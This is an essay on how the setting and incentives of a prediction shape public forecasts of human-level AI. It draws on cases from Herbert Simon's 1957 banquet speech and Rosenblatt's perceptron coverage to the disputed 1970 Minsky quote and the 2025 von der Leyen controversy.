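# How venue and incentives shape AI researchers' public predictions

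## How a setting can change a prediction

AI researchers have been predicting when machines will match human intelligence since the 1950s, and the heads of AI companies now do too. Some of these forecasts appear in technical papers and anonymous surveys, and others come from banquets, press events, funding pitches, product launches and congressional hearings. The dates vary widely, and much of the disagreement is probably honest, since nobody has a reliable way to predict when something will be invented. But a founder raising money and a professor filling in an anonymous questionnaire have different things to gain or lose from the dates they give, so the setting may account for part of the gap between their forecasts.

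Investors use these dates to value companies, legislators use them to decide how urgently to write rules, and researchers use them to choose problems that will still matter in ten years. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, used one in May 2025 to argue for a more flexible EU budget. In her *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025), she complained that the EU commits 90% of its money in advance and offered AI as a reason to stop. She said that at the time of the last budget negotiations "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", but that the Commission now expected it "already next year".

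The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, filed a freedom of information request to find the source of European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's claim about AI. The Commission eventually handed over its sources, which the council identified as statements by three chief executives: Dario Amodei of the AI developer Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia (Combs, 2025, *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*). More than 70 scientists then asked von der Leyen to retract the claim. A spokesperson replied that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI next year, only noting that progress had been faster than older forecasts (RTÉ, 2025, *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*). Two of the critics, Shrishak and Birhane, put the number of signatories at over 200 a week later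 and argued that the same executives' speculation had already shaped the Commission's industrial plans (2025, *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*).

The critics had a good point about where the forecast came from, but that doesn't settle whether it was wrong. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, lists "incentives to hype" among the weaknesses of company leaders as forecasters. It lists among their strengths that they have the best view of the next generation of systems and have recently been the most right. A subtler problem with von der Leyen's sentence is that she compared an old forecast with a new one without saying who made the old one, or whether both forecasters meant the same thing by approaching human reasoning. If the 2050 date came from academics and the new date from chief executives, some of the drop between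 them may reflect a change of forecaster.

### Terms, and four ways forecasts can differ

A venue here means the setting in which someone makes a prediction, including its audience, its rules and what the speaker stands to gain or lose. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a given level. A horizon is the number of years between the prediction and the date it names, so a prediction made in 2025 that names 2030 has a horizon of five years. The distinction is useful because if someone names a date five years away every year, their timeline moves one year later each time while their horizon stays at five years.

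AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though speakers define it differently and often don't define it at all. HLMI (high-level machine intelligence), a term from surveys of AI researchers, is more demanding because it requires that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A researcher could expect AGI in 2030 and HLMI in 2050 without contradiction.

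Forecasts can differ between venues through selection, even when everyone is honest, because different people speak at each one. AI Impacts, a research group that collects and surveys AI forecasts, argues in *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* that people who expect human-level AI in ten years worry about it more than people who expect it in a hundred, so they talk about it more. Publishers also prefer to print their views. People like to say what they think others don't believe, which favours very early and very late dates. Selection starts earlier, when people choose careers, because optimists about AI are more likely to enter the field. In *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, AI Impacts found that people working specifically on AGI gave dates around two decades earlier than other AI researchers did, though it conceded that the specialists might know more. An anonymous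 survey of AI researchers doesn't remove this kind of selection, because everyone who answers has already chosen the field.

Shading is a gap between what a speaker believes and what they say. A founder who thinks "ten to fifteen years" may tell investors "within ten". The shading can be deliberate, or the founder may have given the pitch so often that they half believe it, and a listener usually can't tell which.

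Predictions also pass through a reporting filter, as journalists and later writers choose, shorten or alter what someone said. Compilers of forecasts do this too. The futurist Ray Kurzweil has bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, which requires a machine to be mistaken for a human in conversation. As AI Impacts points out, one widely used collection of AI predictions recorded Kurzweil's side of the bet as a forecast but left out Kapor's, because "it won't have happened by 2029" doesn't look like a predicted date.

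The wording of a question can also change the answers, which is called a framing effect in surveys. Researchers can ask for the year by which AGI is as likely as not, or for the chance of AGI within twenty years, and the two sets of answers may not agree. Predictions made outside surveys are even harder to compare because speakers choose how to express them. Someone who says "It could come as early as 2030" is giving the earliest date they think possible, whereas a survey median is the middle of the respondents' estimates.

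### Ten researchers and a falling median

The median public prediction can differ from the median private one even if nobody changes or misreports their beliefs. Suppose ten researchers privately expect AGI, on one shared definition, in 4, 8, 12, 20, 25, 35, 40, 50, 70 and 100 years. Their median is 30 years. If only those who expect it within fifteen years think the subject is worth a public statement, three people speak, and their median is 8 years, which is 22 years below the whole group's.

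AI Impacts describes a similar case in which ten people write books about the year 2050, each expecting AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 mention it, but the others have no reason to, so a reader who searches all ten books for predictions finds only the early ones.

The other three mechanisms can act on the same ten researchers:

| What an outsider collects | Horizons on record | Median |
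|---|---|---|
| Everyone's private view | all ten | 30 |
| Honest statements from those who volunteer | 4, 8, 12 | 8 |
| The same three, each trimming a quarter off | 3, 6, 9 | 6 |
| A newspaper that prints only the nearest date | 3 | 3 |
| "Yes" answers to "within 50 years?", filed as predictions of 50 | 50, eight times over | 50 |

The odd-looking last row has a real counterpart. AI Impacts found 70-year estimates in the collection that seem to have come from a group whose choices were 70 years, much later, or never. Someone had recorded the first answer as a forecast and dropped the rest. An error like that can push a median later as easily as earlier.

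A reader who sees only the public figure of 6 years can't tell how it arose. In the table, selection accounts for 22 years of the 24-year gap between the private and public medians, and shading accounts for 2. But the public median would also be 6 if all ten researchers had spoken and each had cut their private figure by four fifths. The remedy for selection is to ask the seven who stayed quiet, while the remedy for shading is to stop trusting the speakers' figures. Trends mislead in the same way. If the researchers at 20 and 25 years start giving interviews, the median of the honest public statements rises from 8 to 12, and a journalist may well report that the field has grown more cautious.

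AI Impacts argues that surveys should suffer less from these effects. People answer survey questions by default, mostly agree to take part before seeing them, and gain little recognition for their views if they are anonymous. AI Impacts roughly estimated that the resulting gap between predictions in public statements and in surveys was under a decade, for predictions made up to the mid-2010s.

### The argument that near dates pay

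Selection is the charitable explanation. *The AI Timelines Scam*, a July 2019 essay by Jessica Taylor, offered a much less charitable one. Taylor is a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI.

Taylor argues that optimistic entrepreneurs raise more money than pessimistic ones, because anyone asking for a large sum has to claim that the project is worth it, and an AI project is worth far more if AI is achievable soon. The essay's example is the Human Brain Project, which won very large EU funding after its founder, Henry Markram, wrongly predicted in 2009 that a simulated human brain was about ten years away. According to Taylor, governments also respond to the fear that a rival is ahead, as some did in the 1980s over Japan's Fifth Generation computer project.

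Taylor also argued that the field punishes public doubt, citing hostile Twitter replies to Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had criticised deep learning, the method behind most current AI. If predicting near dates attracts funding and expressing doubt attracts scorn, public discussion will shift toward early dates whether or not they are right. Taylor described an unnamed organisation that expected AGI within about twenty years. Outsiders could not check this forecast because the organisation kept many of its reasons secret, on the grounds that publishing them would speed up AGI.

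Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, first objected in the comments to the vocabulary. He argued that "scam" and "lie" imply deceit, while most of what Taylor described was honest reporting of biased reasoning. He soon expanded the point into a post, *Against Lie Inflation*, arguing that if every unconscious bias makes a person a liar, everybody is one, and the word no longer identifies people who deceive on purpose. The distinction matters for practical reasons as well as for politeness, because a listener should treat a forecaster who is fooling others differently from one who is fooling himself.

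Alexander granted that business was probably too optimistic about timelines. But most of the people Alexander knew who expected AI soon worked at non-profits and hadn't taken their views from industry, so industry's bias was no reason to discount them. Sarah Constantin, a mathematician and writer, replied that non-profits and universities have their own incentives because they sell guidance. A think tank benefits when people believe that a technology has great promise and great danger, and that nobody can navigate it without expert advice. Constantin added that the danger might still be real. The reply is a useful correction because it shows that a research institute warning about AI is not clearly disinterested.

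The sharpest exchange was about what such an argument can prove. Alexander thought one could write an equally persuasive essay about pressure toward long timelines, and that evidence shouldn't move anybody if one could produce it whether or not the claim is true. Taylor answered that the opposite essay would have required lying, and that a court doesn't refuse to hear a case because a lawyer could argue the other side. Both are partly right. Taylor offered some evidence by showing a motive and some instances, but the essay couldn't establish the size of the effect or its net direction after accounting for opposing pressures. Alexander suggested investigating this by surveying AI researchers about what they would feel uncomfortable saying.

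### Reasons to name a far date, or none

Opposing pressures exist. Alexander had often heard people with short timelines say they kept quiet because they feared looking like loonies and alarmists, and noted that each side in a dispute tends to think it is the one being silenced.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute where Taylor had worked, made nearly the opposite complaint in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (December 2025), which criticized Open Philanthropy, a major funder of research on AI risk. He alleged that as late as 2020 the funder's view centred on a median timeline of about thirty years, that this view controlled its grants, and that its staff had told him to expect this when asking for money. If so, applicants had a financial reason to give long timelines, the opposite of the incentive Taylor's entrepreneur faced.

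Yudkowsky had asked for contradiction, and one commenter under his post, who had some inside view of the funder, disagreed in part. The commenter accepted the thirty-year figure but doubted that it had changed many technical grants, since people prefer to fund work for scenarios in which time is short. The commenter had also worked at a research centre with Open Philanthropy money and had asked a member of the funder's staff for an opinion. The staff member declined to give one, so that grantees wouldn't tailor their views to it. That is decent evidence that the funder saw the danger and tried to limit it, though the commenter admitted that researchers may have conformed anyway.

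In another recollection from that discussion, a commenter described a private talk in 2018. The hosts, about two people whom the commenter placed close to Open Philanthropy on AI, said they wanted to take short timelines seriously and demanded confidentiality about it. They worried that other actors would hear that AI was important enough to get into, but not that it was dangerous. This is one person's seven-year-old memory of unnamed speakers, so it is weak evidence. But the motive is coherent, and it would shift public forecasts in the opposite direction from Taylor's, because people with short timelines would keep quiet. In the example above, if the researchers at 4 and 8 years kept silent for this reason, the only public forecast left would be 12 years.

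A founder's rash promise stays in newspaper archives for decades, while a worried researcher's decision to say nothing comes to light years later in a comment thread, if at all. Anyone who uses the public record to compare the pressure to hype with the pressure to stay quiet will therefore tend to overestimate hype relative to reticence.

### What a fair comparison needs

The best way to isolate a venue's effect is to compare predictions the same person made in two venues, which removes selection effects because the speaker is constant. Where no such pair exists, the next best option is to compare two similar groups, such as researchers who give interviews and a random sample of their colleagues.

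The statements being compared should also come from the same years. 80,000 Hours reports that every expert group it reviewed had shortened its estimates recently, so a 2022 survey and a 2025 podcast will show a gap even if venue has no effect. Publication dates can mislead. A contributor replied under Yudkowsky's post that the basic model for a report for Open Philanthropy with notably shorter timelines had existed in a spreadsheet since at least December 2021. The report came out two months after the launch of ChatGPT, so a cynic going by that date might conclude that the funder had waited until such views were respectable.

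The predictions being compared must also define their target the same way. The thirty-year estimate that Yudkowsky attacked came from a 2020 report by the analyst Ajeya Cotra, and his post described it as a forecast of AGI. Cotra had forecast "transformative AI", meaning software with an impact as profound as the Industrial Revolution's, which she took to imply that world economic growth would speed up roughly tenfold. AGI could plausibly arrive some years earlier.

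Even a perfect pair of statements shows only that a speaker said different things in different settings, not which one the speaker believed. Someone in the 2025 discussion wished that people would more often publish hashes of beliefs they can't make public. A hash is a short digital fingerprint of a text that reveals nothing when posted but lets the author prove later exactly what the text was. With enough of these hashes, researchers could measure shading directly. Without them, an anonymous survey is usually the closest substitute.

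## Herbert Simon's banquet speech of 1957 and the technical papers of the same years

Herbert Simon is a good early case because he talked about the future of AI at a dinner, in journals and in private correspondence, over more than forty years. He was an economist and political scientist at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh. He and his colleagues Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw had written the Logic Theorist, a program that finds proofs in formal logic. Historians usually count it as the first AI program.

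On 14 November 1957 Simon spoke at the banquet of the Operations Research Society of America's national meeting in Pittsburgh. Operations research uses mathematics to plan things like factory schedules and military supply. Simon delivered the speech, but its content was both his and Newell's, as Simon and Newell (1958) explained in *Heuristic Problem Solving* with a joke about Jacob and Esau. The society's journal printed the speech early the next year, so the same text is both an after-dinner speech and a journal article. The New York Times (2001) called it a paper in its obituary of Simon.

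### What Simon told the diners

Simon began with the limits of his audience's field, operations research. It worked on well-structured problems, which people can put into numbers and solve by a known procedure. Most executive decisions aren't like that. An executive drafting a sick-leave policy, he pointed out, is searching for words rather than numbers. People handle such problems with heuristics, rules of thumb that often help but guarantee nothing, and programmers had begun to give heuristics to computers. Simon was offering his audience, whose work had mostly helped production-scheduling clerks, a way to help executives with their decisions.

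He then made four predictions for the next ten years:

- A computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules kept it out.
- A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
- A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
- Most psychological theories would be computer programs, or qualitative statements about how such programs behave.

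He added that in a "visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. He gave no date for this prediction, though later writers often conflate it with the other four.

Simon warned the diners that working programs of this kind were "still very few" and gave a list, which the economics blog Conversable Economist reprints. One program had learned to tell the letter O from A. The Logic Theorist proved theorems, and its creators were also using it to predict how people prove them. One computer designed small electric motors for a manufacturer, another played checkers fairly well, and several could manage "the rudiments of chess". The ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois composed counterpoint in the style of Palestrina, and "a competent judge" had told Simon that the result was aesthetically interesting.

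Each item shows that a computer could begin to do a task, but not how fast its performance would improve, which a ten-year prediction depends on. Even the best item, the Logic Theorist, had worked on theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, which Whitehead and Russell had finished before the First World War, so it was some way from proving a new theorem, let alone an important one. Simon said he was also relying on the speed of research in the field, but the field was about two years old.

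### What became of the four predictions

By November 1967 none of the four had clearly come true. The best chess program of that year, MIT's Mac Hack Six, could beat most casual players, according to T. A. Marsland's history in the book that Thompson (1990) introduced. In 1989 the strongest machine, Deep Thought, still lost decisively to the world champion, Garry Kasparov. When the predictions came true depends on how strictly one reads them.

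| Prediction | On a generous reading | On a strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| Chess champion | 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov over six games | 2006, when a program on a desktop computer beat the reigning champion, Vladimir Kramnik |
| Important new theorem | 1996, when a program proved the Robbins conjecture, which a mathematician had posed in the 1930s | By 2026, when AI systems were proving important theorems largely unaided |
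| Music that critics value | 1957, if one competent judge is enough | No agreed date |
| Psychology as programs | Around 1980, if it is enough that psychologists describe thinking as computation | Never |

Simon's chess prediction took forty years to come true instead of ten. Gobet recalls in the obituary *Herbert A. Simon* that Simon felt vindicated after Kasparov's defeat and called the error factor rather small. *A Prediction Ahead of its Time*, an encyclopedia entry, reports that he put it at a factor of four. In a forum post that October, Crocker (1997) objected that IBM had built Deep Blue specifically to beat Kasparov and that the machine probably wouldn't have survived the qualifying rounds for a real championship. That is a fair reading of the word "champion", but stronger programs soon made the objection irrelevant.

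A more serious problem, which Gigerenzer and Goldstein point out in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, is that Deep Blue won by a method Simon hadn't expected. He wanted to extract the heuristics of expert players and teach them to a machine. Joe Hoane, one of Deep Blue's programmers, said that it wasn't an AI project at all and played through "sheer speed of calculation". Gobet reports that Simon was disappointed by this as well as pleased. Simon also deserves less credit as a forecaster, because his evidence in 1957 was about heuristic programs, which weren't what beat Kasparov.

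Conversable Economist quotes the psychology prediction only as far as "qualitative statements", which would make it nearly empty, since almost any theory is a program or a qualitative statement. Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote the full sentence, which requires the statements to be about computer programs. In that form, the prediction failed badly. They went through the 1960s reports of Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, where one would expect the idea to be welcome, and found that as late as 1969 the center had run no simulations of thinking. Its computer was in use for 83 hours in an average week, 56 of them for debugging and maintenance. Even in Simon's own department, he recalled, most of the younger psychologists "felt pushed" and kept as close to the older behaviourism as they dared. Psychologists accepted the general idea only after personal computers reached their laboratories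 in the late 1970s.

### The chess paper of 1958

Later in 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon published *Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity*, a technical paper that compared existing chess programs and described their own, but set no date for beating a champion. Simon's later emails are consistent with this. In 1998 the computer scientist William Rapaport asked him where the ten-year prediction had appeared in print, and Simon cited only the speech.

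The three authors were also modest about their program. They wrote that it still had bugs and that they couldn't yet say much about its behaviour. In *Herbert A. Simon*, an interview for the magazine *Omni*, Doug Stewart (1994) asked how well it had played, and Simon answered "Not well". It had lost to a ten-year-old, though "a pretty bright one". Simon explained that the aim had been to find out how people play chess. That makes the modesty easier to understand, since a weak player can still be a good model of a person.

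So within a year, the same people gave a date at the banquet and left it out of a paper for specialists. This is a venue effect of a sort, because a report on how a program chooses its moves has no natural place for a forecast. But nothing in the chess paper contradicts the speech, and leaving out a date doesn't imply belief in a later one. Someone who compared only dated forecasts might wrongly take the omission for doubt.

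The paper did contain an undated judgment about the future. It discussed whether somebody might find a trick, a machine as unlike a human player as a wheel is unlike a leg, that would play excellent chess but teach nobody anything about thought. It saw no such trick in sight. That was reasonable in 1958, but Deep Blue turned out to be roughly that machine. Marsland writes that AI researchers had long been slow to accept that deeper search could more than make up for missing chess knowledge, even though the results of the 1980 computer championship pointed that way. On method, the careful technical paper therefore misled its readers about as much as the speech did.

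### Bellman's complaint and Simon's defence

Richard Bellman, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, the research institute where Newell also worked, wrote to the journal in March 1958. His letter, *On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell*, advises anyone who wants to be a prophet with honour in their own time to follow what he called the Principle of Optimism: "Never make negative predictions." Acquisition Talk's *General AI and the principle of optimism* (2019), a blog post that reprints more of the letter, argues that optimism gets people to attempt big problems but is a dangerous basis for plans that are hard to reverse.

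Bellman's joke rests on a real asymmetry. A single match can permanently refute someone who says a machine will never beat the champion. If someone says it will happen in ten years and it doesn't, they can say they were early, and they may eventually get to claim they were right, as Simon did in 1997. This gives forecasters a reason to be optimistic even when nobody is paying them. It explains Simon's optimism better than his ten-year deadline, since a vaguer date would have been safer.

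Bellman's second complaint was about vocabulary. Simon had told the banquet that there were already machines "that think, that learn, and that create", and Bellman thought it irresponsible to use such words of machines without carefully defining them. Simon and Newell (1958) summed up the charges in their published *Reply* as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist" and answered them in turn. Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote them as replying that they had used the words without explanation because the words meant "exactly what they mean when they denote behavior of humans".

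That reply is some evidence that Simon wasn't shading his predictions to suit the banquet audience. If he had exaggerated to entertain the diners, he could have moderated his claims in a letter to a technical journal a few months later. Instead, he and Newell restated the boldest part. They had a public position to defend by then, but Simon had talked the same way before the banquet. In January 1956 he walked into a class and announced that he and Newell had invented a thinking machine. In his 1998 email to Rapaport, he volunteered that he regarded the predictions as "a highly successful exercise in futurology". He wrote that his reasons still held and that he would predict the same things again in a comparable situation, adding in brackets that some people never seem to learn. He was 82 and had little to gain from impressing a stranger who wanted a citation.

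His own account of those reasons is thin. He told Rapaport to read the whole article, which bases the predictions on the handful of programs and the pace of research. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI and a friend of Simon's, had asked him about the predictions while working on a book before *This Could Be Important*. In the later book's chapter *Herbert Simon*, she writes that he explained them "not entirely convincingly". She asks what drove him to make such far-fetched claims, and describes a sharply competitive man with a ferocious debating style.

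McCorduck's journal also contains the closest thing to evidence that the banquet itself influenced Simon's speech. In 1976 he told her that what makes a speaker good is the adrenaline he pumps into himself for the occasion, and that afterwards "You're so grateful for crumbs of praise". This is weak evidence, because he was talking about lectures in general, nineteen years after the speech. Stewart reports that Simon was provocative at dinner parties too, where he would ask guests whether they'd rather have real children or disease-resistant AI programs that were otherwise identical, so temperament looks like a better explanation of the 1957 speech than venue.

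Missing the date doesn't seem to have hurt Simon. He and Newell won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, in 1975, and he won the Nobel prize in economics in 1978. McCorduck suspects that critics who called AI a field of failed promises may have had his claims in mind. If she is right, the predictions hurt his colleagues more than they hurt him.

### "Any work that a man can do"

Simon made his other famous forecast in 1960, when he said that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early predictions to their sources for Open Philanthropy, points out that people usually quote this without the sentences around it. Simon was using what he called armchair analysis to try to work out what jobs people would hold in twenty years. He said he didn't have time to give the details, which suggests that this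 forecast also began as a talk.

His argument rested on comparative advantage, the economic principle that work goes to whoever gives up least by doing it, even if someone else does it better. Suppose a machine types 100 pages an hour where a person types 10, and digs 20 metres of rough ground where a person digs 10. If machines are scarce, their owner will use them for typing, where they are ten times as fast as people, and hire people to dig, where machines are only twice as fast. Simon expected people to keep their greatest advantage in rough manual work, operating equipment such as earth-movers, some kinds of problem solving, and services where customers want to meet somebody face to face.

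Muehlhauser concludes that Simon may not have been forecasting anything like HLMI. That seems right as far as cost goes, since HLMI requires machines to do every task more cheaply than people, and Simon thought people would still be worth hiring. But the context doesn't weaken his technical claim. Comparative advantage determines who does which job even if machines can do all of them, and Simon began the disputed sentence with the word "Technologically". He was still predicting that machines would be able to do everything, and in 1980 they were nowhere near it.

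### Dates in technical papers

If technical writing made predictions more cautious, the effect should appear in those of I. J. Good, a British mathematician and cryptologist. He predicted when machine intelligence would arrive four times in reports and articles, and Muehlhauser collected these predictions.

| Year | What Good forecast | Date | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | "A really useful artificial brain" | About 1979 (1972 to 1989) | 20 years |
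| 1962 | A machine that can design a better machine, leading to explosive progress in science | 1978 | 16 years |
| 1965 | An "ultraintelligent machine", far better than anyone at every intellectual activity | More likely than not by 2000 | Up to 35 years |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, give or take ten years | 24 years |

Good's predictions are bolder than anything Simon said at the banquet. Simon predicted a chess champion, while Good expected a machine to take over scientific research, a much larger achievement, within about twenty years. Good's 1965 figure is an outer limit compatible with 1978, so it is not necessarily a retreat. By 1970, his central date was fifteen years later than it had been eleven years before, so his horizon had grown slightly as well.

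Good stands out for stating the uncertainty in his forecasts. In 1959 he gave his figure as 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", on condition that someone built the machine within a century, which he thought more likely than not. That condition could move the date by a decade. If Good put a 60% chance on the machine arriving within the century, and his range was meant to cover about two thirds of the cases in which it did, then he gave it an even chance of existing by around 1989, not 1979. In 1962 he estimated the cost at roughly 500 million dollars, within a factor of ten either way. He also titled his 1965 article *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. A list of predictions that gives only "1978" omits this uncertainty.

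J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist and computer scientist, was far more cautious in his 1960 paper *Man-Computer Symbiosis*. He cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines alone wouldn't do much thinking of military significance before 1980. He wrote that this left about five years to develop a close partnership between people and computers and fifteen to use it, but that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". By that range, machines working alone could replace the partnership at any time between 1975 and 2465.

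A range that wide is almost impossible to get wrong, and it would be little use to someone deciding what to build in 1985. But Licklider was arguing that the partnership was worth having however long it lasted, so he didn't need a date. He only needed the wait not to be too short, because a partnership that became obsolete in two years would hardly have been worth developing. Wide ranges also appeared outside technical papers. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, was quoted in a 1977 article giving a range of five to 500 years. Marvin Minsky, another founder, was more definite in a 1967 textbook on the theory of computation, where he wrote that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

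Several of these forecasts from around 1960 gave similar dates. Good's were for 1978 and 1979, the Air Force group's was for 1980 at the earliest, and Simon's "any work" forecast was for 1980. They described different machines and appeared in quite different settings, but each looked about twenty years ahead. This seems to reflect a belief that optimists shared more than the influence of a particular audience. Not everyone shared that belief. In a 1972 survey, 42% of the computer scientists who answered expected human-level machines to take more than fifty years. The period's one famous forecast that was much shorter, three to eight years, was attributed to Minsky by a magazine reporter in 1970, but Minsky denied having said it.

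## What the press reported: the perceptron in 1958 and Life magazine in 1970

Herbert Simon published the text of his banquet speech, so we can read exactly what he predicted. Two other famous predictions of the period reached the public through reporters. In 1958 the New York Times wrote that the US Navy expected a new kind of computer to become conscious. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence within eight years. People still cite both as examples of researchers' overconfidence, but the researchers complained about the coverage at the time or soon after, and their complaints were at least partly justified.

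### What the perceptron did

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, designed the perceptron, a machine that learns to sort patterns. The Office of Naval Research began supporting his work in July 1957, and he explained the design in his laboratory's magazine in the summer of 1958 (Rosenblatt, 1958). A grid of light sensors feeds, through random connections, into a layer of simple units, and each unit switches on if its incoming signals add up to a threshold. In the simplest version, half the units count towards one answer and half towards the other, and the larger total wins. To train the machine, the experimenter shows it a square and forces the answer "square", which makes the active units on that side a little stronger.

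Suppose a square strengthens ten units on the "square" side, and a circle then strengthens ten on the "circle" side. A new square elsewhere on the grid might switch on six of the first ten but only three of the second. The machine would then answer "square," although it has never seen that picture. Rosenblatt calculated that with 100 units on each side and 100 examples of each shape, a perceptron would be right 92% of the time on shapes it had seen and 85% on new ones.

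The Navy invited reporters to Washington on 7 July 1958, where Rosenblatt showed them a simulation of the perceptron on the Weather Bureau's $2 million IBM 704 computer. The perceptron itself had not yet been built. The simulation learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The next day the Times reported, on page 25, that the Navy expected the eventual machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence".

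### Whose forecasts they were

The Times attributed that list to the Navy. Rosenblatt himself made claims similar to parts of it that year, though his were usually weaker.

| The Navy's expectation, as the Times reported it | The nearest thing from Rosenblatt in 1958 |
|---|---|
| See | A working model that sorts what it sees, within a year |
| Talk and write | A translator with spoken or written output, "one stage beyond" what the perceptron seemed able to reach |
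| Walk | No walking, but perhaps a "robot passenger" on space flights |
| Reproduce itself and be conscious | Possible "in principle" |

The last row matters most, because people remember the claim about consciousness. *The machine that learned too early* (2026), an essay about Rosenblatt, quotes his "in principle" remark and argues that the headlines dropped his caveats. Someone can call a thing possible in principle, meaning that no known law forbids it, without expecting it to happen. Somebody turned the possibility into an expectation, but it could have been the Navy's staff or the reporter. Newspapers elsewhere clearly added some wording of their own. One in Tulsa, Oklahoma, ran the headline "Frankenstein Monster Designed by Navy Robot That Thinks".

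Three years later, in *Principles of Neurodynamics*, Rosenblatt (1961) quoted that headline with disgust, compared the press to "a pack of happy bloodhounds", and blamed it for some of his colleagues' hostility. He also blamed himself, since his early reports had lacked mathematical rigour. Above all, he thought critics had misunderstood his purpose, because he meant the perceptron as a model of the brain and only incidentally as an invention.

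That last complaint is hard to reconcile with his own magazine article, which began by announcing that the world was about to witness the birth of a machine with human qualities. He then suggested that perceptrons might one day prepare abstracts for libraries and land aircraft. At the end, he cautioned that nobody could really evaluate such speculation yet, that practical applications were not to be expected soon, and that the next stage might take "two years or ten years". A reporter who read only the first page would have found claims similar to those on the Navy's list.

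Rosenblatt was much more precise with psychologists. In *The Perceptron*, which *Psychological Review* received eleven weeks before the press event, Rosenblatt (1958) concluded that the machine probably couldn't manage speech and thought without some new principle, because it was bad at recognising relationships between objects. It could learn to name an object's colour if the object was on the left, but it would generally fail at an instruction such as "Name the object left of the square". He compared it in this respect to patients with brain damage. The paper gave no dates for future machines.

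Around the same time, a magazine writer asked Rosenblatt what the perceptron couldn't do. "Love," he answered, according to the text that punctum books reprinted in 2025. "Hope. Despair." In his paper, he told psychologists that the machine couldn't reliably identify which object was next to which. He may have been joking with the magazine writer, or thinking of perceptrons that nobody had designed yet. Still, this is better evidence of a venue effect than anything in Simon's case, because the same person was discussing the same machine, and his interview answer omitted a specific limitation that appears in the paper.

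Rosenblatt's one near-term forecast roughly came true. The *Mark I Perceptron Operators' Manual* (Hay, Lynch and Smith, 1960), written for the finished machine, is dated 15 February 1960, about seven months after his deadline, and the machine may have been working earlier. Much of the rest of what he predicted also came true, some of it within a couple of decades and some only after half a century. Computers now read print, carry out spoken commands and translate speech using neural networks, the family of methods that includes the perceptron. Rosenblatt set no dates for these longer-term predictions, so they can't be judged on timing.

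In a 1963 article that Muehlhauser reprints, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote that machines modelled on nerve cells had "a long-range future", but that he expected few spectacular results from them for a decade or two unless brain science made a breakthrough. He pointed out that the best simulated networks had a few thousand cells, while the brain had about ten billion. His forecast was excellent, but far fewer people have heard of it than of the Navy's prediction of a conscious computer.

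### A reporter visits Shakey

Shakey was a wheeled robot that the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) worked on from 1966 to 1972. SRI's *Shakey the Robot* describes it as the first mobile robot that could perceive and reason about its surroundings. Life introduced it to a mass audience in November 1970 with Brad Darrach's *Shaky, the first electronic person*. Darrach (1970) described following the robot down a corridor at about four miles an hour as it looked into one room after another. In the fourth room, it found a block on a platform, fetched a ramp, drove up it and pushed the block off.

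Darrach then quoted Minsky, who worked at MIT and had no part in building Shakey. Darrach wrote that Minsky said "with quiet certitude" that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being would exist in "from three to eight years". The machine would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. A few months later it would be a genius, and a few months after that its powers would be "incalculable".

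Bert Raphael, one of the leaders of the Shakey project, gave the historian Pamela McCorduck a different account, which Muehlhauser quotes. Raphael said the team spent Darrach's whole visit moving from one computer system to another and never demonstrated anything to him, which would mean that Darrach invented the scene in the corridor. He also said that many of the direct quotations were "imaginary or completely out of context".

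The scene had some basis, since the robot did push blocks about. But Moravec (1998), in *Robot*, writes that Shakey needed hours to carry out such a plan, and managed it only "on a very good day". Darrach also claimed that, with the right equipment and instructions, Shakey could explore the moon for months without a signal from Earth. The historian Daniel Crevier wrote that Shakey could barely get along a straight corridor. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

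Darrach did check the prediction with other people in the field. Many thought Minsky's timetable "somewhat wishful", he wrote, and "give us 15 years" was a common remark. He named none of them, so the remark can't be traced. Fifteen years meant 1985, which was early even by the standards of the time, since only 27% of computer scientists in the 1972 survey expected human-level machines within twenty years. Perhaps Darrach asked mostly optimists. In a seldom-quoted part of the article, he also reported that many computer scientists, mainly hardware engineers, regarded talk of independent computers as "cybernetic hoopla".

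### Whether Minsky said it

According to Crevier, Minsky denied the quotation as soon as he saw it in print and sent out a letter denouncing the article. McCorduck describes a long rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky said that Darrach had made the quotation up. The speed of his first denial counts in his favour, because in 1970 the prediction hadn't failed yet and he had less reason to disown it. Raphael's account and the article's mistakes also support him.

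Minsky's denial is also open to doubt, because a scientist whose colleagues are laughing at a quotation has a motive to deny it even if it is accurate. Muehlhauser asked in 2016 whether anyone still had a copy of the rebuttal. Without a copy, nobody can check whether Minsky rejected the whole conversation or only the number of years.

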